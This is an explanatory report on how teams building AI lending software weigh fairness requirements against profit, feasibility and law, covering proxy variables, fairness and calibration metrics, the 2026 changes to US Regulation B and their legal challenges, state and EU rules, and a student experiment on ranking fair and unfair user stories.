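# Fairness and Ethical Requirements in AI Lending Software: How Practitioners Weigh Them Against Profit, Law and Feasibility

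## What does a team decide when it builds AI lending software?

AI lending software uses statistical models to help lenders decide whom to offer credit, on what terms, and how to respond when a borrower falls behind. Over the past twenty years, these models have taken over much of the work that loan officers once did by judgment. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a large US platform whose software makes approval and pricing decisions without human intervention. The people who build such software decide in advance what loan officers used to decide case by case, such as which facts about an applicant count and how heavily.

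Some of these choices put one group of people at a disadvantage, and a fairer alternative may earn less, take longer to build or raise a legal problem. To guard against unfair decisions, a team can write a fairness requirement, which is a condition the software must meet so that its decisions do not wrongly disadvantage a person or group. The team then has to weigh that requirement against everything else it could build.

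### From the advertisement to the late payment

Lenders face contested choices well before a model scores any applicant. A lender that advertises online picks an audience, but the platform's delivery algorithm determines which members of that audience see the ad. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) models this effect with a skew parameter, which shifts an otherwise equal chance of seeing the ad towards one demographic group. The lender must either accept the platform's delivery or pay for checks and a broader campaign. People who never see an offer don't appear in the approval statistics, so a skew at this stage is easy to miss later.

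Lending software may reject applicants before it estimates their risk. Earnest, a US student loan company, used knockout rules, which automatically decline applicants who fail a fixed criterion. Until June 2023, one rule declined anyone without at least a green card before they had submitted a full application. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the company (2025) that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Earnest denied the office's allegations and paid $2.5 million to settle them.

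In underwriting, a lender uses a model to estimate the risk of a loan, and that estimate drives approval and often price. Disputes are usually about the model's inputs. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans gave weight to the cohort default rate, which the US Department of Education calculates for each college to show how often its borrowers default. The rate measures the event that a lender wants to predict, but using it marks an applicant up or down for the record of other people who went to the same college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Under the settlement the office announced, Earnest gives up both the rate and the immigration rule.

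When pricing loans, a team can use one model to estimate how likely an applicant is to default and another to estimate the most that applicant would pay. It may be tempted to use the second estimate to charge more to people who seldom shop around or who live where few lenders operate. Coots and colleagues report that US courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a reason for price gaps between protected groups and have rejected appeals to "market forces", although no court has yet applied this to algorithmic pricing.

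Once a borrower misses payments, software may rank accounts and recommend whom to offer a new repayment plan and whom to pursue. The team decides what information that ranking may use. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks, and its handbook for examiners, *Fair Lending* (2023), lists servicing and default remedies among the areas where a bank may not treat borrowers differently because of race, sex and similar traits. Using a model that predicts recovery partly from a borrower's address could lead a bank to do so unintentionally.

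### User stories and the backlog

Developers usually encounter such choices as user stories rather than as questions of fairness. A user story describes a wanted feature in one sentence, from the point of view of someone who would use it, usually in the form "As a [user], I want [feature] so that [benefit]". The stories go into a backlog, the ranked list from which the team picks its work. Ranking them is called prioritisation. Because a team can build only so much at a time, a low rank often means the feature is never built.

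For *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 stories about a fictional lender's AI system and had pairs of software engineering students rate each from 4 (high priority) to 1 (very low, or do not implement). One story is fairness-risking because its feature could introduce bias or exclude people. In it, a loan officer wants the system to flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for additional scrutiny to minimise risk. In a fairness-aligned story, a customer with little credit history wants the software to consider alternative data when assessing creditworthiness. In a neutral story, a loan officer wants automatic document verification and approval workflows to save time.

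Three reviewers from different disciplines agreed on these labels, but the labels are still debatable. Alternative data such as rent payments can help an applicant who would otherwise be rejected for a thin credit file, but the OCC lists new or alternative data sources among the changes that can raise a bank's risk of discriminating. Automating an approval workflow is neutral only if the workflow's rules are neutral. The user story format also makes some harms hard to spot, because a story includes the person a feature affects only if that person is also its user. The story about flagging includes the loan officer's reason for wanting the flag but nothing about the applicant.

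### One feature under four considerations

Most of the reasons people give for building a feature or leaving it out fall under four considerations. Fairness is whether the feature would wrongly disadvantage a person or group. Business value is what it would earn or save the lender. Technical feasibility covers the data, effort and upkeep it would need. Legal compliance covers whether the lender may legally use the feature and what the lender would have to show a regulator.

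Under the neighbourhood flag, two applicants with the same income, debts and repayment record would be treated differently because of where they live. Extra scrutiny means delay, more documents and more chances for a reviewer to find a reason to refuse, even though it is not itself a denial. Residence can also stand in for ethnicity or another trait that should not count, as Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*.

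The business case given in the story is lower risk. The flag would lower risk only if the neighbourhood adds something useful to what the lender already knows about the applicant, which a team could check on past loans before building anything. The team would also have to weigh any gain against the reviewers' time and the loss of sound borrowers to quicker competitors. The OCC similarly tells banks that treating an area unfairly can mean missing out on loans to people able to repay.

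The flag would be technically very easy to build, because the application already contains an address and public statistics give average incomes by area. The alternative-data story would need new suppliers, and the team would have to retrain and retest the model on their data. If the team ranked the two by effort alone, it would put the flag, which risks unfairness, ahead of the alternative-data story, which supports fairness.

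The legal answer turns on why the lender chose neighbourhood income and on what follows from the choice, and it needs some vocabulary.

### The legal terms

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law forbids lenders to base decisions on. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers all credit and lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of certain consumer rights. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans and lists the first five of these, plus disability and family status. Neither law makes low income itself a protected characteristic.

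A proxy variable is an input that is not a protected characteristic but closely tracks one. Deleting race from a model leaves its proxies in place. Fuster and colleagues found in 2022 that flexible mortgage models could reconstruct excluded racial and gender characteristics from other variables, according to *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026). One component of a system can also pass a proxy to another. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank in which one component scores the risk of money laundering, using nationality and place of birth because regulation requires the check. A second component uses that score to set credit lines, which may therefore depend on nationality even though the second component never receives it.

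Lenders mostly screen variables for proxies one at a time. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 people who work in or around US fair lending. One of them, a former regulator, described a traffic-light system in which institutions ban the variables on a red list, study those on a yellow list further, and keep a green list for variables with a clear and defensible link to credit.

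Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently on the basis of a protected characteristic. In one of the OCC's examples, a bank set a credit card limit of $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for older applicants. Disparate treatment does not require prejudice. Redlining is a form of disparate treatment in which a bank provides unequal access to credit because of the race or other protected characteristic of an area's residents. If a lender chose the neighbourhood flag for this reason, the flag is redlining, regardless of the story's details about income.

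Suppose instead that the lender cared only about income. The flag could still have a disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. An older OCC example is a bank that made no home loans below $60,000, which could shut out people who live where houses are cheap. A challenger first shows that a specific practice produces a significant gap between groups. The lender may answer with a business justification, an argument that the practice meets a legitimate business need. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the "effects test", under which that answer held only if no less discriminatory alternative could meet the same need. The test had been in federal credit rules since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, until the Consumer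 Financial Protection Bureau removed it in 2026.

A less discriminatory algorithm (LDA) is an alternative model that performs about as well as the original but has smaller gaps between groups. Teams can often find one because models built with different inputs and settings may predict default almost equally well while approving somewhat different people.

### Putting numbers on fairness and performance

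A requirement that software be "fair" is too vague for a team to test. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". This does not define fair treatment, and financial background might mean income, employment history or residence. They argue that a usable requirement specifies whom it protects, which characteristics should not affect the decision, which inputs the team can justify using even if they widen a gap between groups, and which notion of fairness applies.

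The simplest notion compares approval rates. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is

AIR = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the reference group.

If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, the adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, meaning Black applicants are approved three quarters as often as White applicants. A team could use the ratio to write a testable requirement, for instance that no new version of the model may lower it. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't have data on applicants' race, so they estimate it from surname and address. Coots and colleagues caution that a low AIR may reflect real differences in creditworthiness, so the ratio alone does not establish discrimination.

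Model builders use other metrics, AUC and KS, which measure how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. KS (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) is the largest difference, across all possible cut-offs on the score, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers classed as risky. If the cut-off with the largest difference classes 70% of defaulters and 30% of repayers as risky, KS is 0.40.

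Both measures depend only on the order in which the model ranks people. Calibration concerns the size of the estimate: do predicted and actual default rates agree? Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, define a group-calibrated score by the condition

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s,

where Y = 1 stands, in lending, for a default, S for the score and A for the group. Among applicants with a score of 10%, then, one in ten defaults, and this holds within every group.

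A model can do well on AUC and still misestimate default risk for some groups, so a team that tracks only AUC can miss the problem. Coots and colleagues trained one model on the platform's data without race or gender and a second with estimates of both. Their AUCs were 0.665 and 0.667, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Yet the first model clearly underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women, while the second was calibrated for every group.

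### Why equal approval rates and calibrated scores can conflict

Imagine two groups of 100 applicants and a model that scores each applicant's risk of default as either 5% or 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the lender approves anyone below 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 5% score | 80 | 40 |
| Applicants with a 20% score | 20 | 60 |
| Expected defaults if all 100 got loans | 8 | 14 |
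| Approvals | 80 | 40 |

The AIR for group B is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.50, although the lender applies one rule and each score means the same thing in both groups. The lender could equalise approvals at 80 by also accepting 40 of the riskier applicants in group B. That group would then have 10 defaults (2 from the safer 40 and 8 from the riskier 40), against 4 in group A. But this requires a separate cut-off for each group, which is disparate treatment. The lender could instead keep one cut-off and relabel those 40 people as 5% risks. The score would then no longer be calibrated, because people in group B with a 5% score would default at a rate of 12.5%. Approving all 200 applicants would equalise approvals with a single cut-off and a calibrated score, but expected defaults would rise from 6 under the original rule to 22.

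The average of a calibrated score over a group equals that group's default rate. If two groups default at different rates, their average scores must differ, and so must their score distributions. A particular cut-off may still pass equal shares of both groups, but this isn't guaranteed. Benger and Ligett note that equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible outside trivial cases.

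Comparing default rates among approved borrowers does not avoid this difficulty, because the rates can differ between groups even when the lender holds everyone to the same standard. Under a single cut-off of 10% default risk, for example, one group's borrowers may cluster around 2% risk and another's around 9%. Coots and colleagues call this the problem of inframarginality and compare profits on loans instead.

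Their audit also shows the conflict in real loans. Switching to the model that includes race and gender would have corrected the calibration, but it would have cut approvals of Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raised Black borrowers' average annual rate by 0.8 points. It would also have broken the law by using race and gender as inputs.

The numbers in the table depend on what the lender knows. Suppose better data could split the 60 riskier applicants in group B into 30 with a 5% risk and 30 with a 35% risk. Expected defaults stay at 14 and the score stays calibrated, but approvals in group B rise from 40 to 70 and the AIR rises from 0.50 to about 0.88. This is the hope behind using alternative data. Coots and colleagues write that extra predictors might close the calibration gap they found, but that it is unclear what those predictors would be or whether a lender could feasibly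 collect them.

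## What does the law require of a lending team at the end of 2026?

Disparate treatment is still illegal under US federal law for every type of loan. Liability for disparate impact now depends on the type of loan and the borrower's state, because in July 2026 a new federal rule removed it from the regulation that covers most consumer credit. Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact on home loans and under many state laws. The European Union has written rules specifically for credit scoring.

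### Statutes, complaints and examiners

ECOA applies to any creditor in every aspect of a credit transaction, and it protects small-business borrowers as well as consumers. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home, and loans secured by one, such as a home equity line. A mortgage lender therefore has to satisfy both statutes, while a student lender has to satisfy only ECOA.

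Someone who believes a lender has discriminated can complain to an agency or sue, but this works poorly when the lender uses a model. A rejected applicant sees one refusal and a few stated reasons, and cannot see how the lender scored everyone else. A borrower who paid a slightly higher rate because of a proxy variable will probably never suspect it.

Supervisory agencies send examiners to a lender on a schedule or because its figures look odd, and the examiners can read files that no applicant could obtain. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026), an analysis of a state bill, describes how this works for mortgages. Lenders publish data on each loan under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975. Those data cannot prove discrimination, but regulators use them to choose which lenders to examine, and examiners then read the borrowers' full files. A team that expects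 an examination has to be able to explain its model before anyone has alleged a fault.

According to the committee, federal agencies slowed or stopped their fair lending examinations in 2025. Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, adds that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has lost 65% of its fair housing enforcement staff and that the Department of Justice has dropped pending redlining cases. The administration also tried in 2025 to cut off funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces ECOA against many lenders. Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, reported in September that a federal judge had found the attempt unlawful and unconstitutional, as two other judges had. The rulings protect the Bureau's funding but do not require it to examine lenders for disparate impact.

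### The rule of 22 April 2026

Regulation B sets the detailed rules that lenders must follow under ECOA. The CFPB took it over from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011 and published its most far-reaching revision, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April 2026, with effect from 21 July. About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the draft, most of them against it, but the CFPB adopted it as proposed.

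The largest change concerns disparate impact. The Bureau replaced the effects test with a statement that ECOA does not provide for such a test.

The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law reaches disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of an action as well as the actor's state of mind, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Court found such text in the Fair Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. The Bureau finds no such text in ECOA. When the Federal Reserve Board wrote the effects test into Regulation B, it relied on committee reports in which members of Congress endorsed the test. The Bureau now considers those reports too weak to make up for the missing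 text.

The 2015 decision poses a problem for this argument because it held that section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which deals with lending, covers disparate impact. That section has no phrase about consequences either. It forbids discrimination in home loans "because of" race and the other listed traits, much as ECOA does for credit in general. The Bureau replies that the Court barely explained its section 805 holding and relied on a 1979 case, *Harris*, about a statute in which neighbouring words did refer to effects. ECOA has no such neighbouring words. A judge who finds that distinction weak could readily use that holding to restore the effects test.

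Opponents of the rule also argue that Congress saw no need to spell out disparate impact liability in ECOA because the courts already understood it. The Supreme Court had created that liability in *Griggs*, a 1971 employment case. When Congress rewrote ECOA in 1976, the Senate report cited *Griggs* as a guide for applying the new text. The Bureau answers that legislators vote on a statute's text, not on the reports that accompany it.

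The Bureau also gives two practical reasons, which it presents as concerns rather than findings. The first is that fear of liability leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they write their policies, which ECOA exists to prevent. The second is that lenders avoid cheaper or newer methods because they cannot predict the effect on each group. The first concern has some force where a lender would equalise approvals by setting a separate cut-off for each group. It has much less where a team compares several models, none of which uses race, and picks the one with the smallest gap.

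Under the rule, a neutral criterion still violates ECOA if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that ground. This makes a team's own records more important. A case about the neighbourhood flag, for instance, would depend on the reasons the team gave for it in tickets, emails and minutes. The new text does not settle whether a team shows intention if it tests a variable, learns that it tracks race closely and keeps it anyway for a small gain in accuracy.

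Some older duties also apply to model builders. The Bureau's commentary lets a credit scoring system use only one protected characteristic, age, and only if the lender has validated the system statistically and never counts old age against an applicant. A lender that buys a score built on pooled data must check it against its own borrowers once it has enough of them, and must adjust any system that stops predicting risk soundly. The Bureau remarks that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and that the danger of disparate treatment arises when staff add their own discretion. That is true of disparate treatment in the narrow sense, but it does not address a model that has learned to reconstruct race from other inputs.

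The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which campaigns and litigates for borrowers, lists other duties that the rule did not change. Lenders must still notify applicants when they refuse credit, keep records and observe limits on the information they may request. A team cannot choose a model whose refusals nobody can explain, even if it is more accurate, because the lender would be unable to give the reasons that the notice requires.

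### Advertising and special programmes

The second change narrows the ban on discouragement, which protects people before they apply. Under the old wording, a lender could not make statements that would put off a reasonable person on a prohibited ground, and the official commentary extended this to "acts or practices". According to NCLC, these included targeted advertising, all-white casts in advertisements and sending people of colour to a different office to apply. The new wording covers only words and images, and applies when the lender knows or should know that they would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The Bureau adds that encouraging one group to apply cannot discourage another group that never received the message.

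This matters a great deal for lenders that advertise online, because the people left without an offer by the skewed ad delivery described earlier receive no statement. NCLC predicts a rise in digital redlining, with lenders showing their best products to a selected audience and steering others to more expensive ones. NCLC is an advocacy group, and it made this forecast before the rule took effect and without giving figures. But the legal point behind the forecast seems sound, since a person who is never shown an advertisement has little basis for a complaint under the current Regulation B.

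The third change affects lenders that want to help a disadvantaged group more than the law requires. A special purpose credit programme lends to a class of people whom a lender's normal standards would exclude, and ECOA allows it to select borrowers by traits that lenders otherwise may not use. Regulation B used to require a for-profit lender to show that the class "probably would not receive such credit" or would get it on worse terms. Now the lender must show that the class would not receive the credit at all, and it may not select by race, colour, national origin or sex. If it selects by another protected characteristic, such as age or religion, it needs evidence that each borrower would otherwise have been denied the loan because of that characteristic. It must also explain in writing why a programme without such criteria would not work.

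NCLC calls for-profit programmes "functionally unavailable" under these conditions. The Bureau notes that such programmes are uncommon, so the change may directly affect few borrowers. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the Bureau has also withdrawn its earlier advice on how to set one up. Lenders with existing programmes face conflicting pressure from federal and state officials. HUD is investigating Wells Fargo's efforts to expand home ownership among households of colour, including its special purpose programme, and on 18 November 2026 a group of states wrote to the bank to oppose the investigation, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026).

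A product team can still widen access based on characteristics the law does not protect. A programme for people with thin credit files, or for first-time buyers below a certain income, does not select borrowers by race or sex.

### The suits against the rule

Two groups of plaintiffs want the courts to strike the rule down. Two non-profit fair lending organisations and two private consultancies filed the first complaint in Washington, DC, on 27 May, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The consultancies presumably stand to lose work if lenders have less reason to test for disparate impact.

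The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts ECOA and abandons fifty years of consistent practice without good reason. They also object that the Bureau allowed only 32 days for comment, did not consult a panel of small businesses and failed to weigh costs and benefits properly. Finally, they challenge the authority of the official who issued the rule. The president had removed the last Senate-confirmed director, and the plaintiffs maintain that federal law does not allow an acting director to fill a vacancy created by a removal.

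The Bureau had answered several of the procedural points in advance. It said the volume and detail of the comments showed that people had enough time to comment, and it certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small lenders, which in its view made the panel unnecessary.

The plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. On 29 October, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) sets out their objections to all three changes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from NCLC, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs. On the day of filing, Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal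 battle as ongoing. More than three months after the rule took effect, no court had set it aside.

The result is hard to predict because the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and since its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. For that reason, an industry commenter had urged the Bureau to delete the effects test and say nothing in its place. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's guide for clients, leaves open whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

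In the meantime, ECOA protects a lender that follows the rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. This protection covers only claims under ECOA.

### The Fair Housing Act after the rule

The older standard still applies to home loans. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, and the CFPB has no power to change that. In January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal its regulation on who must prove what in these cases. Repeal would leave lenders and borrowers without a detailed procedure, but it would not undo the Court's decision, as NCLC points out. Judges would go back to that decision for the method.

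The Court held that a statistical gap in approval rates is not enough by itself and that a challenger must identify the policy that causes it. This is easy when the cause is a single input or a knockout rule in a lending model, but much harder when the gap arises from hundreds of variables acting together. A more complex model therefore gives the lender a better defence, but it also makes the cause harder for the lender's own staff to find.

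A company that offers both mortgages and personal loans could in principle test only the mortgages for disparate impact, but industry comments suggest that lenders do not expect to treat the two so differently. One trade commenter told the Bureau that lenders would still have to examine the effects of neutral policies because other federal and state laws require it. Several commenters asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders may keep estimating the make-up of their applicant pools for this purpose.

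### State law and California's new examinations

According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination. These laws differ in the traits they protect and in whether they cover disparate impact. NCLC highlights the strong statutes in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in a letter that a credit decision with a disparate impact may break state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

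The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (September 2026) sets out the shared position of fourteen state attorneys general. They maintain that the ban on unjustified disparate impact remains enforceable and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite it by order or memorandum. According to a footnote, the guidance "creates no rights or obligations beyond existing law". It shows a lender which officials intend to bring cases, but the lender still has to check each state's statute to see what cases they could bring.

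California has gone further with a new form of supervision. The California Fair Lending Examination Act (AB 801) requires the state's financial regulator to examine lenders for discrimination at least once every four years. *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust* (McNamara, 2026) reported on 6 October that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the act the week before. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 at the earliest, because the legislature did not pass it as an urgent measure.

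The bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in June covered state-regulated banks, credit unions and residential mortgage lenders. Examiners could question a lender's staff under oath, and the lender would pay for the examination. Findings would go to the lender and law enforcement but not to the public. The bill's author had promised to limit examinations to mortgage lending. After the bill passed, its sponsor, the advocacy group The Greenlining Institute, quoted her describing examinations of "covered mortgage lenders". A company that makes only personal loans is therefore unlikely to be examined under this law.

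The committee also caught a drafting error in the June text, which required the regulator to correct any unjustified disparate impact on the groups listed in the Unruh Civil Rights Act, California's broad anti-discrimination statute. The Unruh Act forbids only intentional discrimination, so the bill's author agreed to rely on the Fair Employment and Housing Act for discriminatory effects. State protection can therefore be uneven, and a lending team has to know which of California's seven credit discrimination laws cover a model's discriminatory effects.

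Bankers' associations opposed the bill because of its cost. They argued that it would duplicate existing reviews and take staff at small banks away from serving customers, although the regulator may accept another agency's examination in place of its own. Greenlining replied that the bill created no new substantive duty and would only enforce existing ones. Both can be right, because lenders bear most of the cost of a fair lending duty when someone checks their compliance.

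### Earnest: a state case about two inputs

The July 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and Earnest is the clearest example of how a state official examines a lending model. The attorney general's office objected to the cohort default rate and the green card rule, but not to automated underwriting as such.

The office also objected that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them partly on its underwriters' discretionary decisions. A model trained this way can learn the underwriters' habits, good and bad, and apply them to every applicant. The office alleged, too, that some refusal notices did not give applicants accurate reasons. Earnest agreed to test its models for unfair outcomes, adopt written policies for them and report to the office on its compliance.

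Earnest had stopped using the cohort default rate almost eight years before it settled. The input probably looked like sound practice when someone on the team chose it, but the company had no disparate impact test on file to defend the choice.

The case would be harder to bring under federal law now. Student loans fall outside the Fair Housing Act, and under the CFPB's new reading of ECOA, the cohort default rate would be lawful unless Earnest had picked it to disadvantage Black or Hispanic applicants. Federal rules also let a lender consider immigration status when assessing its chances of recovering a debt. But the state's consumer protection law has not changed, and the office that reached the settlement led the multistate guidance a year later. No court ruled on the allegations, so the settlement shows what one enforcer will pursue but not whether a judge would have agreed.

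### The European Union

European law regulates credit models through rules on discrimination, data protection and the safety of AI systems. The discrimination rules resemble the American effects test. EU directives on ethnic origin (2000) and sex (2004) forbid indirect discrimination in services offered to the public. A neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. It is hard to call a model necessary if a less harmful one would serve the lender equally well.

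The second set of rules comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a machine takes alone and that seriously affect a person. On 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court rejected the argument, previously made by lenders, that only the bank's later step was a decision. The rule still applies if an employee simply confirms whatever the score suggests. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented, and safeguards apply in each case.

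On 27 February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an account of how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must disclose the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. A team building for the European market therefore needs a model whose individual decisions it can explain in this way, which may rule out some designs however accurate they are.

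The new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, brings similar protection into lending law. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not ordinary mortgages. Lenders must use relevant information on income, spending and other financial circumstances to judge whether a borrower can repay. They may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, or information from social networks for this. If they assess the borrower automatically, the borrower can ask for a person to step in, for an explanation and for a review of the decision. The directive also forbids discrimination against legal residents of the EU because of their nationality or place of residence, so a European lender could hardly adopt Earnest's knockout rule.

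The AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Whoever builds such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, examine the training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Before using one, a lender must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The Act sets no minimum for the adverse impact ratio or any other measure of fairness, so the team must choose its own measure and defend that choice.

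These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the start to 2 December 2027. The delay does not affect the GDPR, the court's rulings or the Consumer Credit Directive.

### Design choices by jurisdiction

The table applies these rules to choices that might be in a team's backlog. "Contested" means that officials or courts disagree, or that the answer depends on facts the team must establish first. A home loan must satisfy both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, and any American loan must satisfy both federal and state law.

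| Design choice | US federal: most consumer credit | US federal: home loans | US states that recognise disparate impact | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or sex as a model input | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Age as a model input | Permitted in a validated score that never counts old age against an applicant | Permitted on the same terms | Contested; varies by state | Contested; needs an objective justification |
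| Neutral input that widens a gap without a business need | Permitted under the 2026 rule, which two suits challenge | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden for ethnic origin and sex |
| Neutral input chosen in order to disadvantage a protected group | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Automatic refusal of applicants without permanent residence | Contested | Contested | Contested; Earnest gave it up in Massachusetts | Forbidden if it turns on a legal resident's nationality |
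| Loan advertisements shown only to a selected group | Permitted under the 2026 rule, which two suits challenge | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| For-profit loan programme reserved for one race or sex | Forbidden under the 2026 rule, which two suits challenge | Forbidden under the same rule | Forbidden under the same federal rule | Contested; depends on national rules for positive action |
| Social network data in a credit assessment | Permitted unless chosen as a proxy in order to discriminate | Permitted if any disparity is justified | Permitted if any disparity is justified | Forbidden for loans under the Consumer Credit Directive |
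| Refusal by a model alone | Permitted with a notice of reasons | Permitted with a notice of reasons | Contested; some states may add duties | Permitted on limited grounds, with human review on request |

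## How do people rank fair and unfair loan features, and what reasons do they give?

The law leaves a lending team many choices, and the team makes most of them when it ranks its backlog. Researchers have run two experiments, both with students, on how people rank a backlog that mixes harmful and useful features. In the lending experiment, mentioned earlier, Magalhães and colleagues had pairs of software engineering students rate 24 user stories for a fictional lender's AI system.

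### The lending backlog

Eight of the stories were fairness-aligned, eight were fairness-risking and eight were neutral. Three reviewers from software engineering, human-computer interaction and the social sciences first classified the stories independently. They then discussed their disagreements and reworded or reclassified stories until they agreed on every one, which took three rounds. The students did not see the labels.

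Fifty-four undergraduates who had taken a course on software requirements volunteered. The researchers paired them at random and gave each pair about an hour, or roughly two and a half minutes per story. Each pair had to agree on a score for each story, from 4 (high priority) to 1 (very low, or do not implement), and write down their reasons.

Each student filled in a private form about gender, race, sexual orientation, disability, neurodivergence and social background only afterwards. The researchers then looked for a trait that divided the pairs into groups of similar size and chose sexual orientation. They call the 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQ member "LGBTQ-diverse" and the 14 pairs of two heterosexual students "non-diverse". They asked so late for ethical reasons, because researchers cannot expect LGBTQ people to disclose their orientation on request.

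The task was easier than ranking a real backlog. Each pair scored the stories one at a time and could give all of them a 4, so nobody had to drop a profitable feature to make room for a fair one. The lowest score could mean either that a feature can wait or that nobody should ever build it. The students may also have known what the researchers were looking for. According to the paper's description of the briefing, pairs reduced or removed a story's priority when they found it potentially unfair or discriminatory. If the students heard this as an instruction, the experiment measures how well they spot an unfair feature when asked, rather than how much they would care about it unprompted.

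### What the pairs chose

The table gives the average number of stories per pair and, in brackets, that number as a share of the eight stories of that kind. Magalhães and colleagues published the figures in four rows. The figures in the other two rows follow by subtraction, assuming every pair scored every story.

| Decision | LGBTQ-diverse pairs (13) | Non-diverse pairs (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-risking story rejected (score 1) | 5.23 (65%) | 4.29 (54%) |
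| Fairness-risking story scored 2 or 3 | 1.31 (16%) | 2.29 (29%) |
| Fairness-risking story given top priority (score 4), by subtraction | 1.46 (18%) | 1.42 (18%) |
| Fairness-aligned story given top priority (score 4) | 1.69 (21%) | 2.21 (28%) |
| Fairness-aligned story scored 2 or 3 | 5.54 (69%) | 5.00 (63%) |
| Fairness-aligned story rejected (score 1), by subtraction | 0.77 (10%) | 0.79 (10%) |

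Both groups rejected more than half of the fairness-risking stories but gave top priority to nearly one in five, or about three stories for every two pairs. That share is high for a task in which rejecting a feature had no consequences, and shipping even one unfair feature makes a product unfair.

LGBTQ-diverse pairs differed from the other pairs mainly in rejecting about one more fairness-risking story out of eight. They approved just as many, so the extra rejections replaced middle scores. This could matter in practice because a story with a score of 2 or 3 stays in the backlog, where the team may build it later, while a rejected story is dropped.

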